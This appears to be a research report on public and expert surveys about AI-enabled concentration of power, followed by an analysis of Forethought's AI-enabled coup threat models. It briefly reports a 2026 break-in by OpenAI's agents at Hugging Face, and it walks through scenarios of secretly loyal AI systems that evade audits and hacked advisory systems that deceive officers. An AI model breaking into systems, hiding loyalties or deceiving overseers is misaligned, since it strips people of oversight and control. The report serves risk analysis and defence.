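The 18% figure is the average of the experts' probability estimates, not the share of experts who expect a catastrophe. A minority with very high estimates can raise an average well above the typical answer. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. For power centralization, the experts had no historical frequencies on which to base their estimates.

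These qualifications are easy to omit. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* mentions the $100 billion threshold but not the unfair benefits, and describes the risk as "AI-driven concentration of power". A reader could easily conclude that experts see nearly a one-in-five chance of dictatorship.

### Forecasts with stricter definitions

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The 18% for power centralization is about fifty times the highest tournament estimate.

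Much of the gap may come from definitions. One tournament counted only catastrophes with at least 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion. The participants also differed, because tournaments include superforecasters, who tend to give lower estimates than subject experts. Nobody has asked both groups the same question about concentrated power, so the two effects can't be separated.

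The tournament figures can't serve as a low estimate of domination either. A dictator who took over the world without mass killing would not count under a definition based on deaths. The same limit applies to newer work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. The institute asked in late spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. A forecasting question meant to measure the fear of domination would have to define the loss of political control, whatever the number of deaths.

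The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which several governments supported, synthesizes existing research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Because its conclusions about any danger, including concentrated power, rest on other people's studies, it should not be counted as another independent forecast.

### AI researchers on authoritarian rulers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers about one form of political control. Respondents to its 2023 survey rated their concern about eleven bad scenarios over the next thirty years, according to TIME's *Katja Grace*. One was that "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers that survey of 2,778 researchers, reports that more than half thought this scenario and five others deserved substantial or extreme concern.

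AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents its December 2024 survey as the latest in a series that began in 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, between 69% and 72% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about each of three scenarios: authoritarian control, growing inequality, and dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

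False information (83%) and large-scale manipulation of public opinion (77%) worried more researchers. A powerful AI with badly set goals worried far fewer (46%). Many more AI researchers were therefore seriously concerned about human rulers who use AI than about an AI that pursues the wrong goals. A much smaller poll from October 2026 had a similar result. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that most of the 103 researchers questioned by the publication Cybernews saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and in its effects on society.

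The AI Impacts item is about rulers who are already authoritarian. It doesn't cover whether AI would bring new dictators to power or let one of them rule other countries. It also measures concern, not probability, so a researcher who thinks such control is already happening in a few states might give the same answer as one who thinks it could spread everywhere.

The sample has limits as well. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the survey is because of misunderstandings. The low response rate would skew the results if worried researchers were more likely to reply, but it does not by itself make the answers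 wrong. The answers are also nearly two years old and predate the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face.

In a separate question, researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports that the median estimate was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Half the researchers answered 10% or less, but high estimates from others raised the mean.

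This 18% does not measure the same thing as the 18% in the Delphi study. The AI Impacts question had no 2030 deadline, and a financial loss would not have qualified. It is also unclear whether a world dictatorship would count. Someone who took the question to be about humanity losing power to machines might say no, because a human dictator would still be in charge, while someone who took it to be about nearly everyone losing their say might say yes.

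Despite their concern, the researchers disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When asked what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

### Probabilities from individual researchers

The numbers individual researchers gave in September 2026 were mostly about extinction. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. In response, the head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams said publicly that the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was above 10%, according to Insider.gr. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible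 loss of control in the very near term.

After Coxon's resignation, the nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the interviews, gives two estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented, so their views can't be averaged into an expert opinion.

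None of these estimates is a probability of an AI-enabled coup or a lasting dictatorship, and nobody can convert them into one. The two risks partly exclude each other, so if Irving's even odds are right, at most half of the probability remains for all other futures, including one in which a dictator rules the survivors for good. The researchers' reasons also concern AI takeover rather than human rulers. In a takeover, a would-be dictator loses along with everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said in the same interviews that superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

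Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, assesses the risk of people using AI to seize power by first considering how often coups happen without it. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, from August 2025, he says military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own power, are also rare, but he considers them a real possibility even without AI. He cites Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which observers widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. Davidson thinks AI makes executive coups "a fair bit more plausible", mainly because a leader would need fewer people to cooperate.

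Forecasters can start from the historical record of ordinary coups, but they have to judge how much AI adds to the risk. They would also have to specify which countries the estimate covers, over what period, and how much AI must contribute before a coup counts as AI-enabled. Executive coups are especially hard to score, because two forecasters could watch the same events and disagree about whether the prediction had come true. A military coup usually has a date, but Davidson describes executive coups as much fuzzier, because the leader removes one check after another and people may agree only later that the old order has ended.

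### Experts who expect less

Some scholars doubt that AI gives rulers as much control as many researchers fear. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that the owner of any system for predicting dissent must choose a threshold for flagging people. If the threshold is low, the state punishes many harmless people and provokes a backlash, but raising it too far means missing real opponents. The article describes rulers alternating between the two, with China as its main example.

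Suppose a state monitors 50 million people, 5,000 of whom are plotting against it, and its system judges 99% of each group correctly. The system would catch 4,950 plotters but also flag about 500,000 innocent people, so only about one suspect in a hundred would be guilty. In this example, a stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 5,000 but miss half the plotters. Better AI would ease this trade-off, but plotters are so rare that even a small error rate would produce many false alarms.

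The argument is a strong reason to doubt that control would be effortless, but it does not show that dictatorship is unlikely. A ruler may accept half a million false suspicions if people are too frightened to protest. Many past repressive states lasted decades with far worse information.

Other experts have different priorities or expect slower progress. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words. A researcher could give it a 10% chance and still worry more about a more immediate danger. Portfolio also reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Someone who doubts that AI will soon be able to replace soldiers and officials has less reason to expect an AI-enabled coup by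 2030, whatever they think of the politicians who might attempt one.

Experts' forecasts of AI progress also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about the automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Any estimate of when AI could let a ruler do without human helpers is subject to this uncertainty, in addition to any uncertainty about coups.

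## Where do the public and experts differ?

Most polls of the public and surveys of experts use different questions, so a gap between their results may reflect the wording rather than a real difference in opinion. Fewer studies cover both groups. They show experts are far more optimistic than the public about AI in general, but they contain very little about who might use AI to dominate a country or the world.

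### Influential people and the US public

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 US adults with 100 people whom Time magazine named in 2023 as the most influential in AI. The paper calls the people on Time's list "influencers", but only 31% worked in industry, while 19% were academics and 11% worked in the arts.

The 330 adults, who matched the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, took part through an interactive website. They first wrote down their own fears and hopes about AI. They then browsed a gallery of the influencers' views and had to read those of at least five people. Finally, they compared pairs of statements drawn from 20 fears and 20 hopes that influencers had expressed. For each pair, they imagined a future ten years away and picked the aim they wished the money had been spent on.

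Job losses were the most common theme in both groups. In the public's own words, the next most common themes were better social services (especially medicine), irresponsible use of AI, higher productivity and misinformation. Among the influencers, they were loss of privacy; irresponsible use and the need for regulation; innovation; and global conflict. Both groups raised the subject of power, but members of the public mentioned unauthorised surveillance and exploitation by companies and governments, while influencers talked about arms races and a shifting balance of power between countries.

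In their summary, Moreira and colleagues say the public fears AI getting out of control while influencers emphasise regulation. Their results support this only weakly. Loss of control is not among the five main themes in what the public wrote. It does better when people choose between pairs, but so does regulation.

| Public's rank, of 40 | Aim, in brief |
|---|---|
| 3 | Don't let AI operate without human oversight |
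| 4 | Set clear objectives and strict guardrails for AI |
| 6 | Prevent AI from destroying humanity |
| 9 | Prevent AI from centralising power in a few hands |
| 33 | Promote inclusive and democratic AI development |
| 39 | Avoid AI-driven competition between democratic and authoritarian countries |
| 40 | Avoid strict regulations that slow AI down |

Concentrated power came ninth overall and fifth among the 20 fears, so people took it seriously when they saw it on a list. They cared much less about rivalry between democracies and dictatorships, although a country that won might dominate many others. Some may have ranked it low because they want their own country to compete.

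The exact ranks are uncertain. With 330 people making ten choices each, every statement appeared in at most about 165 pairs, so the share of pairs it won has a margin of error of nearly eight points. The aims also came entirely from the influencers, whose views participants had just been reading. And a question about spending doesn't quite measure fear, because someone may be terrified of a danger they think money can't prevent.

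### Which influencers came closest to the public

To find out which influencers the public agreed with most, Moreira and colleagues calculated a misalignment score for each group of them. They gave every statement a rank from 0 (the public's top choice) to 1 (its bottom choice), and then averaged the ranks of the statements a group had made, counting each statement as often as the group mentioned it:

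misalignment = sum of (mentions × rank) / sum of mentions

Suppose a group mentioned concentrated power three times and rivalry between democracies and dictatorships once. These concerns have ranks of about 0.21 and 0.97, so the group's score would be (3 × 0.21 + 0.97) / 4, or 0.40. Chance would produce a score of 0.5, and lower scores mean closer agreement.

Influencers under 38 came closest to the public, followed by academics, people who weren't billionaires, white influencers and those who worked outside Silicon Valley. Influencers over 38 were furthest from the public. The groups closest to the public had preventing a powerful few from controlling AI as one of their themes. The older influencers talked more about democratic oversight and global instability, and the billionaires talked more about productivity, creativity and leisure.

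These groups are small and overlap. Only 11 of the 100 were billionaires, and a young academic outside Silicon Valley counts towards three of the closest groups, so the scores can't show whether age, wealth or occupation explains the differences between them. The scores also don't capture any fear that the public has but no influencer mentioned.

The comparison has a more basic weakness, which Moreira and colleagues acknowledge. The public answered set questions about fears and hopes, whereas the influencers had given interviews to Time's reporters, who tailored the conversation to each person's achievements. The researchers then picked out fears and hopes from the published interviews, inferred some from context, and reworded them in a common style. An engineer asked only about medical software might be very worried about dictatorship but have had no reason to mention it. The absence of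 a fear from an interview is therefore poor evidence that the person was unconcerned about it.

Moreira and colleagues also suggest that influencers emphasise regulation "seemingly to deflect attention" from an alleged focus on making money. This is their inference, as they didn't measure motive and an interview can't show whether a call for regulation is sincere. The list of influencers includes artists, academics and political advisers, who may not have an AI product to sell. The influencers didn't all favour regulation either. Some raised the fear that strict rules would slow AI down, which the public ranked last.

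### The same questions for both groups

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison, because the Pew Research Center asked both groups many of the same questions. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Between August and October 2024, it surveyed 1,013 US-based experts who had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences. Pew could not weight the experts' answers because there are no reliable figures on the make-up of the AI profession, so those answers represent only the experts who replied.

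| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over 20 years | 35% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 35% | 20% |
| They want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
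| They worry more that US regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 58% | 56% |
| They have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| They have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |

The public and experts disagreed strongly about whether AI would do good, but had similar views on who should control it. These findings are compatible because an expert can expect AI to cure diseases and still think the companies building it need stricter rules.

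McClain and colleagues asked how concerned people were about seven dangers: bias, impersonation, misuse of personal data, inaccurate information, people not understanding what AI can do, loss of human connection, and job losses. None of the survey questions was about one company, government or machine gaining power over everyone else, so the surveys can't show whether experts fear this more or less than the public does.

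A few survey questions come close to the subject. Control over AI in one's own life is a kind of power, but someone who wants to refuse a face scan at the airport may not be thinking about dictatorship. Elections are more relevant because they are one of the main ways to remove a ruler. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about elections, which reversed the usual pattern. 61% of experts expected AI to have a negative effect, compared with 50% of the public. Almost a quarter of the public were unsure, which could account for the gap. Respondents may also have been thinking of fake videos, which can harm a country without anyone seizing control of it.

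Trust in companies bears most directly on who should hold power over AI, and the experts were divided on it. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would act responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in private business. The public's figure was 59%, almost the same as the academics'.

### A more pessimistic group of experts

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, also compared people who work on AI with people who don't, and found much less optimism among the practitioners. They recruited volunteers in 2025 through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and a survey-exchange website. After removing unsuitable responses, such as those from self-described practitioners who rated their AI knowledge as low, they had 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public. Most lived in Europe, and 30% of the public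 respondents worked in technology outside AI.

Among the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative and 77% expected a negative effect in the long term (the suggested timeframe was the next ten years). Among practitioners, the shares were 46% and 51%. Loakman and Lin reported that the difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the answers overlapped considerably. By their test statistic, a randomly chosen practitioner would give a more favourable long-term answer than a randomly chosen member of the public about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure would be 50% if the groups held identical views.

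Loakman and Lin didn't ask about domination or concentrated power, but they did ask whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data without explicit consent, which is partly a question about what companies may take from other people. Most of both groups were opposed (90% of the public and 64% of practitioners), but 31% of practitioners were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, since easier access to data could help their careers.

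Loakman and Lin's sample is too small and self-selected to represent either Europe or the AI profession, but it is more useful for comparing groups of experts. In Pew's survey, 15% of experts expected a negative effect, compared with 51% of Loakman and Lin's practitioners. This 36-point gap is larger than the gap between experts and the public in either survey, which was 20 points in Pew's and 26 in Loakman and Lin's. The surveys used different questionnaires in different countries and years, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 36 points reflects a real difference of opinion. Still, surveying a different set of experts could have produced quite different results.

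### Expected dates and greater worry

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same forecasting questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The public expected AI that can complete long tasks to arrive later than the experts expected. This doesn't support the idea that the public worries more about AI because it expects powerful systems sooner.

Such AI could replace more of the officials a ruler depends on. Experts expect it sooner than the public does, which would give them more reason to worry now if both groups thought it equally dangerous. But the public was more worried in Pew's surveys, so the difference in expected dates can't fully explain the difference in worry.

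Expectations about when powerful AI will arrive could still partly explain some individuals' fears. Some people expect it next year, which an average date doesn't show, and they may be the most frightened. The institute and Pew also surveyed different people, about two years apart. And many of the dangers that worry the public, such as surveillance and fake videos, don't require an AI that can do long tasks.

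Other answers in Pew's surveys suggest that the public and experts expect different things from AI. McClain and colleagues found that 74% of experts, but only 17% of the public, thought AI was extremely or very likely to make people more productive over the next 20 years. Asked whether AI would think on its own, 40% of the public called it extremely or very likely and 22% called it unlikely, while 48% of experts called it unlikely. The public was thus more inclined than experts to expect AI that thinks for itself but does little for productivity. That would explain why someone who expects slow progress might still fear an AI that rules, although "think on its own" is a loose phrase that experts may have taken to mean consciousness.

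### What researchers have compared

The table below summarizes the evidence on each part of the fear. "Directly compared" means researchers asked both groups the same question in one project. "Inferred" means the answer comes from separate surveys with different questions.

| Part of the fear | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Who would hold power | **Inferred.** More worried about people who use AI than about AI agents acting alone (Quinnipiac) | **Inferred.** More often seriously concerned about authoritarian rulers with AI than about AI with badly set goals (AI Impacts) |
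| How far it would reach | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
| When AI could do long tasks | **Directly compared.** Later than experts expect (Forecasting Research Institute) | **Directly compared.** Sooner than the public expects (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| When anyone would dominate | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
| By what mechanism | **Inferred.** Surveillance, manipulation and suppression rank above a superintelligence with power over civilisation (Clearer Thinking) | **Inferred.** Manipulation of public opinion and control of the population by rulers rank above AI with badly set goals (AI Impacts) |
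| How likely major harm is | **Directly compared.** 35% call it extremely or very likely within 20 years (McClain and colleagues) | **Directly compared.** 20% call it extremely or very likely within 20 years (McClain and colleagues) |
| How likely domination is | **Unknown** | **Unknown.** The Delphi panel's 18% covers a much broader category |

Researchers who compared the public and experts directly asked about AI that can do long tasks and about "major harm", rather than about domination. Somebody might use AI that can do long tasks to gain power, and "major harm" could mean anything from mass unemployment to war.

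The inferred cells suggest that both groups seem to worry more about people who use AI than about AI that acts for itself. The percentages can't show which group holds this view more strongly, because Quinnipiac made people choose between two dangers, while AI Impacts let researchers rate each danger separately. The public results are also American, whereas AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at international venues.

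The surveys don't separate control of one country from control of several, so it is unclear how many countries either group has in mind. A simple question could ask both groups to estimate the chance that, by 2040, one government or company will use AI to control the decisions of at least three countries against their will. Researchers could then change who holds control, the number of countries or the date to see which change makes the two groups disagree.

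### Why the answers differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between surveys comes from differences in their questions. Moreira and colleagues asked people to rate their fear and hope separately, and hope was slightly higher, by 0.8 on a scale from −10 to 10. McClain and colleagues asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel, and 51% were more concerned than excited, while 11% were more excited. Both samples were designed to resemble the US population. But wording can't explain the 39-point gap between the public and experts on AI's effect on the country, because both groups answered the same question. Wording remains a strong explanation for apparent disagreements about domination, since no survey has asked both groups about it in the same words.

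Differences in knowledge may explain the gap in optimism, but the evidence is mixed. Pew found that 98% of its experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Moreira and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a scale of AI literacy were more hopeful, but people whose jobs required extensive training were less hopeful. Loakman and Lin found no significant difference between public respondents who worked in technology and those who didn't.

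The evidence suggests that knowing more about AI does not reduce the fear of concentrated power. Clearer Thinking found no link between self-rated knowledge and concern, while Bryson Gillette found that high scorers were more likely to share this fear and were also more enthusiastic about the benefits. If knowledge raises both hope and fear, teaching the public more about AI would not remove this worry.

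Experts also have different stakes in AI. Three-quarters of Pew's experts expected AI to benefit them personally, and many presumably earn a living from it. A translator or a cashier may see it mainly as competition for their job. More than half of the public (56%) were extremely or very concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of experts. Self-interest could also explain why experts in private business trust companies more than academics do. But trust might instead explain where they work, since people who trust AI companies are more willing to work for them.

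Employment in the industry doesn't explain most of the gap in optimism between experts and the public. Among experts at colleges and universities, 55% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 63% of those in private business and 17% of the public. Academics also have grants, reputations and their students' job prospects at stake, so self-interest could still explain some of their optimism.

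Results also depend on which experts are surveyed, and Pew's figures allow a partial estimate of how much. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women and the same views within each group, the overall figure would have been about 50%. The gap with the public would then have been 33 points instead of 39, so the balance of men and women explains only a small part of it.

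Other choices about whom to count as an expert may have larger effects. Pew looked for conference authors and presenters, Loakman and Lin relied on volunteers, Moreira and colleagues used a magazine's list of influential people, and the Delphi study recruited specialists in AI risk and governance. A survey of experts from AI companies and a survey of scholars of dictatorship could both accurately report their experts' views on concentrated power, yet reach opposite conclusions about whether the public worries too much.

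## How could a country be seized with AI, or by AI?

Surveys measure how worried people are about a seizure of power, but not whether one could succeed. That depends on what a plotter needs, which so far has mainly been other people's help, and on how much of it AI could supply.

### Why coups are hard

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officers to pass on orders, and officials to keep the country running afterwards, and any of them can refuse. According to Forethought, coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

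Some coups have needed very few people. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. Forces that small could not have beaten a whole army, so most of each country's army must have stood aside.

Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), explains why armies do this. He studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. In his account, a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Officers rarely want to fight their own countrymen, and ending up on the losing side is very dangerous. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that they also can't tell who is winning during a coup. Each officer therefore tries to join the side he thinks most others will join.

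This can allow an unpopular coup to succeed. Suppose an officer loses 10 points if he is on the losing side, and another 2 if he supports plotters he dislikes. If he thinks the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, he loses an average of 10(1 − *p*) + 2 points by joining it and 10*p* by opposing it. He therefore loses less by joining once *p* is above 0.6. If enough officers believe the coup has a better than 60% chance, they all join and it succeeds, even though none of them wanted it.

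Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. They seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes another tactic from Singh's book, in which the plotters gather the top commanders, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook.

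The same mechanism can defeat a coup. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) retells Singh's account of the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, in which the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread the story that many soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and they cancelled their attack on parliament.

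Orbach accepts most of the theory but thinks Singh underrates the importance of people's beliefs. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and Orbach's own cases look different. When rebels occupied central Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards them until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered the army to suppress the revolt. In the calculation above, that is like raising the officer's dislike from 2 points to 10, so that he would not join even if success were certain. Civilians can matter too. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a television station, but the president reached the public through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

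Some people won't help a coup whatever its odds of success, and many others would go along with one but doubt that their colleagues will. That refusal and doubt protect a government, and both might be missing if AI systems did soldiers' jobs.

### An AI workforce loyal to one leader

Davidson wrote Forethought's April 2025 report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It concerns future AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can also control robots. The researchers identify three ways such systems could remove a plotter's need for human helpers.

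In the first, a leader openly replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him. A president could argue that military robots should follow the commander-in-chief, since weapons have never been able to refuse orders. Davidson suggests on the AXRP podcast that this might even be legal in the United States, because the Constitution has no provision for a robot army, although he thinks it would violate the document's clear intention.

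A leader could seize a country with AI only if the AI can do the work without human help, the state deploys enough of it, and it obeys the leader's illegal orders. AI could end up obeying such orders without anybody planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority. Machines that refuse illegal orders would block this route, as would a chain of command in which no single person controls enough machines to seize power.

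Forethought argues that competition between countries could force armed forces to automate quickly, even though they normally automate slowly and test new weapons for years. It also argues that a coup doesn't require a fully automated army. In Davidson's example, 10% of a force's AI systems are loyal to the plotter and seize power unopposed, because the other 90% are designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

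That example works only if the remaining forces stay out of the fight. In past coups, troops stood aside partly because they didn't want to kill their countrymen, but they may be willing to shoot down drones. A half-automated army would therefore keep some protection against a coup, as long as its human units could still fight the machines and knew that other units would too.

### Secret loyalties

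A company executive can't openly demand that the army's robots obey him, so he would have to hide their loyalty. According to Forethought, he could start by replacing his own company's researchers with AI systems that follow his orders. He would then tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, until secretly loyal systems were designing equipment for the armed forces.

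To seize a country with AI that is secretly loyal to them, plotters would have to alter the AI without anyone in the company noticing, keep the loyalty hidden through every test, and get the compromised systems into the military. A good audit would expose the loyalty. If the military also used systems from a second, independent supplier, the compromised ones would be much less useful to the plotters, because the others might resist.

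Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought describes current deception of this sort as basic and easy to discover, so a hidden loyalty might well be detected. But Forethought also argues that a developer with a large lead would understand hidden loyalties better than any auditor, and might not give auditors the access they need.

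On the AXRP podcast, Davidson takes seriously the objection that a plotter's hidden control of AI systems could be discovered. Someone could invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model, or find evidence in the training records. A modern military would also use hundreds of AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, and contractors would review the designs. Keeping all of it secretly under one person's control might be impossible, and the plotter couldn't know in advance whether it was.

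Even mediocre audits can make such a plot risky. If each audit had only a 20% chance of finding the loyalty, five independent audits would find it about two times in three. But audits that rely on the same methods are not independent, and if every auditor had to use tools from the leading developer, five audits might be little more likely to find the loyalty than one.

### Exclusive access to the best AI

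A plotter could also gain an advantage by having far better AI than anyone else. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a developer could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain, each of which might do a month's thinking or more in a day. A few people with sole use of such a workforce could put it to work in four fields:

- **Weapons.** The AI designs drones and the factories that make them, with no human engineers who might report it.
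- **Strategy.** It looks for legal loopholes, useful allies and the best moment to act.
- **Persuasion.** It writes propaganda and runs election campaigns.
- **Cyber offence.** It takes over military machines or communications that other people have built.

These abilities may not arrive together. In an AXRP episode recorded in 2025, Davidson was already impressed by studies of AI persuasion but expected strategic planning to come later. He reasoned that AI systems train on many conversations that show what persuades people, but on far fewer records of political plans and their results.

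Someone plotting to seize a country with AI needs a lead over other developers, control over who uses the AI within their own project, and some way to turn the AI's good advice into power. Sharing the same capabilities with legislators, auditors and the public would remove the plotter's advantage.

If rival developers have similar systems, they could warn the government or help it to resist. Forethought gives several reasons why rivals might not have such systems. Training costs are rising, so fewer companies may be able to compete. A government might merge the leading projects for security. AI that speeds up its own development could turn a short lead into a long one. If a developer used a model privately for six months before releasing anything comparable, and AI research were running at ten times its former speed, outsiders would be behind by what used to be five years of progress.

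The last of these reasons depends on an acceleration that may not happen, and without it a lead of a few months would probably not be decisive. But rival AI is also less useful against a leader whose machines are openly built to obey him. Davidson points out that a rival's AI could advise the opposition, but nobody outside the government could install it on the government's robots. Competition between developers is therefore a poor defence against a president who sets the requirements for the army's software, though it is a good one against exclusive access.

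The three dangers also reinforce each other. An openly loyal AI workforce can build secret loyalties into its successors, and a secretly loyal system can do its best work for the plotter while giving everyone else bad advice.

### Seizing power through the military

Forethought illustrates how all three could combine in a fictional story about Nathan Reeves, who runs a government AI project.

1. In 2030 the US government moves all frontier AI development into Project Prometheus and gives Reeves very broad authority over it.
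2. Reeves replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. The people most likely to notice a plot are gone.
3. He worries that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, recommends making all future systems secretly loyal to him.
4. His AI workforce does so. Outside testers find nothing, because the project is far ahead of everybody else.
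5. The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that share the hidden loyalty.
6. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The generals can't countermand him, and he declares himself head of state.

A second project of similar ability could have exposed the loyalty at step 4, and a rule against using a single supplier could have limited the damage at step 5. Neither would help by step 6. Reeves doesn't need to bluff the generals in the way Singh describes, because they have just seen their own machines ignore their orders.

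The story ends before Reeves has to govern. He would still have to deal with state governments, foreign allies and any human troops outside Washington. Davidson recounts on AXRP that widespread discontent once led a military government in Ghana to hand power back. Davidson thinks powerful AI could change this by replacing the workers and officials who refuse to cooperate. That would be a much larger task than surrounding a building, because Reeves would need robots in power stations and hospitals as well as in the army.

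Another of Forethought's scenarios needs no robots. Most officers have come to rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A handful of plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This is Singh's mechanism, with the AI system as a more effective substitute for a radio station. Officers might expose the trick by telephoning one another, so it would work best where they had stopped doing that.

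### Building a private army

A company could try to avoid the military by making its own weapons. Today this would be slow and easy to notice, because thousands of people would have to take part. In Forethought's scenario, a company replaces all its employees with AI, which invents years' worth of technology in months and earns trillions of dollars. The company builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture tiny drones that attack key military and government officials.

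Arms manufacturers have weapons, but Davidson knows of no case in which one staged a coup. On the AXRP podcast, he suggests this is because the soldiers who operate the weapons are loyal to the law and because several suppliers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and a single dominant AI developer could remove the second.

Physical production is a harder obstacle. However clever the AI is, somebody has to mine metal, generate electricity and build machines, and a government can see a large factory. Forethought answers that the factories needn't be secret, since a company could build them for ordinary business and convert them later. It therefore wants governments to supervise factories according to what they could produce, whatever their stated purpose.

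This answers the point about secrecy but not the one about time, because the government in the story lets one company build a huge industrial base before trying to break it up. The government could act earlier, while it still had the only army. Davidson is also unsure whether exclusive access to AI would be enough alone for an executive coup, and says that the scenario of building a force from scratch relies on "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence.

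### An elected leader who removes the checks

An elected leader already has legal authority, so he doesn't need to seize a building to take control. He can fill the courts with supporters, weaken the legislature and change the rules for the next election. Kais Saied, the president of Tunisia, is a recent example of a leader whose power grab crushed a democracy, according to the Journal of Democracy.

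AI could help such a leader at each stage. Governments seldom use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff, and Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce every minor law against his opponents. Loyal AI systems could replace the civil servants, including election officials, who delay improper orders or report them to the press. In the report's scenario, the leader also uses AI to win elections by landslides, then stages a cyberattack on the country's infrastructure and blames a foreign power. He uses the attack to justify emergency rule and eventually dissolves the legislature.

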